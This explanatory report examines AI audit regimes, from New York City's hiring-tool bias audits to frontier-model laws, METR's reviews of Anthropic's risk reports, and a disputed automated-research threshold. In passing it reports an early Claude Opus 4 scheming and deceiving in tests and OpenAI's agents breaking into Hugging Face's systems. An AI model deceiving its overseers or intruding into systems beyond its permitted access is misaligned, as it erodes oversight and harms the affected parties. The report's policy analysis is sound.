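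Raji, Xu and colleagues want audit results recorded in a register, with at least a summary available to the public or to vetted applicants. They also describe an incentive from American accounting, where a public board inspects audit firms and publishes a defect only if the firm fails to repair it within 12 months. An evaluator could apply the same rule to a gap in a frontier developer's monitoring, but 12 months would be too long because the industry replaces its models so quickly.

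### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City was the first place to make companies commission and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms. Under Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, an employer that uses certain automated tools to hire or promote people must have an independent auditor test them every year. The employer must also publish the results and tell candidates about the tools. The law does not place these duties on the company that makes the software.

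The main measure is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = group's selection rate ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 30 of 100 men and 18 of 100 women, the impact ratio for women is 0.18 ÷ 0.30, or 0.6. Federal guidelines on hiring treat a ratio below 0.8 as a possible sign of discrimination, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer can publish the 0.6, keep using the tool and still comply, although the rejected women might sue under discrimination law. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded to the law, notes that the audits cover only race and gender, and only this type of bias.

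Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, as LegalReader points out. The law covers tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making". Under the city's narrow interpretation, this means an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule other conclusions. An employer whose recruiters weigh the score equally with an interview can conclude that it needs no audit. Outsiders cannot easily check how much weight the recruiters really gave the score.

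Few employers published anything under New York City's AI audit law. About two months after it took effect, Fleischer-Black, in *NYC AI Audit Law*, found only five companies' results. *Null Compliance* checked 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected all the audits they could find up to early November 2024, a total of 116.

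None of these counts gives a compliance rate, because an outsider cannot tell why an employer has no posted audit. Of the 373 employers without one, some may not have used such a tool, some may have decided that theirs was exempt, and some may have broken the law.

The regulator also had trouble enforcing the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the state's auditors found 17 possible violations among 32 companies where the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one. The department struggled most when an employer disclosed nothing and posted no audit, according to a newsletter from the Comptroller that 100 Percent Bronx (2025)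 reposted, so an employer could best avoid the law by disclosing nothing.

The fines are $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, according to Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024). Each day of use counts as a separate violation, so 30 days could cost an employer $44,000. But if the chance of getting caught is 5%, the expected cost is $2,200, which may be less than the price of an audit.

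The department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. More inspections and better handling of complaints should make the department more likely to catch violators, but they won't change the rule that lets an employer publish a bad result and keep using the tool.

### Laws and pledges for frontier developers

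The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) treats Local Law 144 as an example of states and cities regulating AI without broad national legislation. States have also regulated frontier models this way. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Their scope depends on figures a regulator can check, such as the computing power used to train a model and the developer's revenue, so a company has less room to exempt itself.

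| Rule | Who it covers | What it checks | Who sees the result | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations; most duties apply above $500 million in annual revenue | The company's own safety framework and risk assessments, plus serious incidents | The public, with redactions; incident reports go to the state | Up to $1 million per violation |
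| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers | The company's safety framework, plus serious incidents | The public and a new state office | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Makers of models with "systemic risk", normally those trained with more than 10^25 operations | Model evaluations, which signatories of the code must usually open to outsiders | The EU's AI Office; the public may get a summary | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
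| White House accord, September 2026 | Six companies that signed | Internal controls, audits and board oversight | Nobody has a legal right to see it | None |

SB 53 does not require an outside audit. A large developer must describe in its framework how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and state for each new frontier model how much outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so.

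The law does make a developer follow its published framework. An evaluator who shows that a company broke its framework therefore gives California's attorney general a case. But the company writes the framework and can revise it, as long as it publishes the change and the reasons for it. The maximum fine for one violation is also only $1 million, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue.

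Companies can keep their more ambitious promises voluntary, so that the law doesn't enforce them. Anthropic, for example, published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and left its main safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, voluntary. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons among the changes to that policy since the previous report. A company may have good reasons to revise a threshold, but a voluntary promise is least dependable when keeping it would hurt the company's business.

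SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but the law limits that term to risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Deception by a model counts only if the model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

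Nobody is known to have been hurt when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, so on a plain reading of SB 53, OpenAI would have had to report the break-in only if it involved deception of that kind. The RAISE Act shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours, but the deadline doesn't apply to events that fall outside the definition.

The European Union comes closest to requiring outside evaluation. Developers that sign its code of practice promise to let independent evaluators test models with systemic risk. They can skip this if the model is at least as safe as a similar one they have already assessed, or if they searched for qualified evaluators and found none. They also promise not to go ahead with a model whose risks they judge unacceptable. That gives a finding some force, but each developer writes its own criteria for acceptable risk, so it could accept all of an evaluator's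 evidence and still judge the risk acceptable.

Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. The AI Act's duties to evaluate models and reduce systemic risks still apply to companies that don't sign, and under the Act the European Commission could enforce them from August 2026. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the largest fine would be €300 million.

The White House accord has no such force. The FTC could accuse a signatory of deception for claiming to have passed audits that never took place, as it accused IntelliVision over its claims about bias. A signatory that quietly let its audits lapse would be much harder to pursue. The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill on frontier AI, was still a proposal in early December 2026.

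### What developers did with outside findings

Developers have acted quickly on specific flaws they could reproduce. In 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, found two vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. Its testers combined them with another attack and could take over a user's session about half the time. OpenAI wrote that it fixed the flaws within one business day. The company had little to dispute, and leaving the flaws open would have put its customers at risk.

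The effect of a warning about how a model tends to behave is harder to trace. In 2025 Apollo Research advised Anthropic not to release an early version of Claude Opus 4 because it schemed and deceived too often in tests. Anthropic released a later version and said it had largely fixed the behaviour. The company had seen similar problems in its own tests, so it might have made the change without Apollo's advice, just as IBM might have updated its classifier in 2018 without an external audit.

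Outside reviewers have also influenced what Anthropic writes about risk. In March, METR (2026) reviewed two versions of the company's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage, and expected the public version to end up resembling the later one. In May, METR (2026) criticised Anthropic's argument that the same model was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. The argument drew on a staff survey whose size, wording and answer options METR found inadequate, and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before automating all of it.

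A small survey can mislead even when everyone surveyed gives the same answer. If all 16 people in a random sample of staff say no, up to 17% of the whole staff could still say yes, at the 95% confidence level.

METR then updated its review to allow for the changes it expected Anthropic to make. In *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR still judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. But METR agreed that the risk was very low, because evidence since the model's release, including METR's own tests, indicated that the model could not automate research in key fields. METR disputed the quality of the argument, which gave Anthropic no reason to withdraw the model.

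### A threshold crossed in November 2026

METR's next review of Anthropic's work on automated research, published on 5 November, considered whether Anthropic had met its early-warning threshold, which was a much closer call. The threshold requires the pace of progress to double, with a plausible link to AI. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that the company compares the pace with what it would expect without significant help from AI, and with its fastest sustained progress before it had such help. The trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. The company can meet the threshold by observing this pace or by expecting it.

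Anthropic's public report in August put the speed-up below a factor of two. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

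No measurement of this kind could settle whether the true figure was above 2. If the 1.97 had a standard error of 0.3, for example, the chance that it was would be about 46%. Anthropic thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low, which would reduce that chance. When the evidence is this close to the threshold, the outcome depends on who interprets it, and Anthropic's policy gives Anthropic that role.

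The company's public position then changed within about two weeks. Zinner traces the change through Anthropic's filings for its planned share sale.

- **26 October:** The prospectus warns that Anthropic might not notice a significant acceleration until after it has happened.
- **2 November:** An amended version adds that this has already happened in the past, and says Anthropic "may imminently meet" the threshold.
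- **5 November:** METR publishes its review.
- **9 November:** Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 says that the model has not met the threshold, though the assessment is uncertain.
- **10 November:** A second amendment says that Anthropic has met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models.

This sequence does not show that METR's review caused the change. Anthropic called the threshold imminent three days before METR published. METR's team had worked with the company since August and may have influenced its staff before that statement, but both organisations may have drawn similar conclusions from the same data.

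Investors are another possible explanation. American securities law makes a company liable for misleading statements in a prospectus, and that liability is a stronger incentive than any METR could offer. Zinner found the decision in the filing but no separate announcement of it in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

If the threshold is met, the plans in Anthropic's policy are for measures short of a pause, such as recording critical AI development work, using AI to watch for threats from both staff and AI systems, and doing more security research and alignment tests. The policy also includes more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them on its own.

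A British parliamentary committee then tried to see the evidence behind METR's wider assessment. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but refused to hand over the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that this made METR's work hard to verify, and called it a trade-off that the company continued to assess. White also cited voluntary steps and chief executive Dario Amodei's call for laws that would include a speed limit on AI that improves itself. Although Anthropic accepted the finding and supported legislation on the problem, neither METR nor the committee could make it act on either.

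### Objections to mandatory audits

A law could require developers to admit auditors and respond to what they find. One objection is the cost. Raji, Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that public companies spend $2.2 million on average to comply with American financial reporting rules. That would be 0.44% of revenue for a company at SB 53's $500 million threshold, but it could ruin a startup, which is a good reason to exempt small developers. For frontier audits, the demand on experts' time may be a bigger problem than the money. When cities began grading restaurants, inspectors spent time on the grades that they could have spent on worse hazards, and a badly designed mandate could similarly waste the time of the few qualified AI evaluators.

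Local Law 144 shows that audits can become a formality, since an employer complies by publishing a ratio, whatever the ratio is. Research on accounting standards is mixed on how to prevent this. More rule-based procedures reduced errors in Belgian audits, but overly detailed standards can make auditors complacent and worse at handling unusual cases. A mandate might also reduce what companies disclose voluntarily. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, praises Anthropic for revealing new and sometimes alarming information when it did not have to. If every sentence created a legal risk, the company's lawyers might cut the report to the required minimum.

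Auditors can become too close to the companies they audit whether audits are voluntary or mandatory, but a law can reduce that risk. A two-year randomised trial found that environmental auditors reported more accurately when they were paid from a common fund rather than by the firms they inspected. A legislature could create such a fund with a levy on developers. The legislature would still have to guard against companies influencing the rules, as Microsoft did when it supported Washington's law on facial recognition.

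The objection that it is too early to set standards is harder to answer. Even with an established health code, food safety inspectors who saw the same conditions disagreed 60% of the time about how to apply it, though training and peer review made them more consistent. Frontier evaluators have no comparable code for loss-of-control risks. Even with extensive internal data, METR's and Anthropic's researchers could not be sure whether a threshold had been crossed. A legal pass mark would therefore be partly arbitrary, and a developer that met it could advertise an unsafe model as approved.

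A law can require a response without setting a pass mark. It could give a developer 60 days to tell an accredited evaluator in writing what it will change or why it disagrees, and require the developer to publish both the evaluator's finding and its own reply. Such a rule would have made Anthropic explain publicly why it described 1.97 as less than two. Audits can also help standards develop, as *Gender Shades* did for an engineering standard on facial analysis.

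A company could still reply without addressing the finding, or promise a repair and not make it, so the evaluator would need the right to audit the system again. Repeated audits of Facebook found that its advertising system was still discriminating in job and housing ads after the company had indicated that it no longer was.
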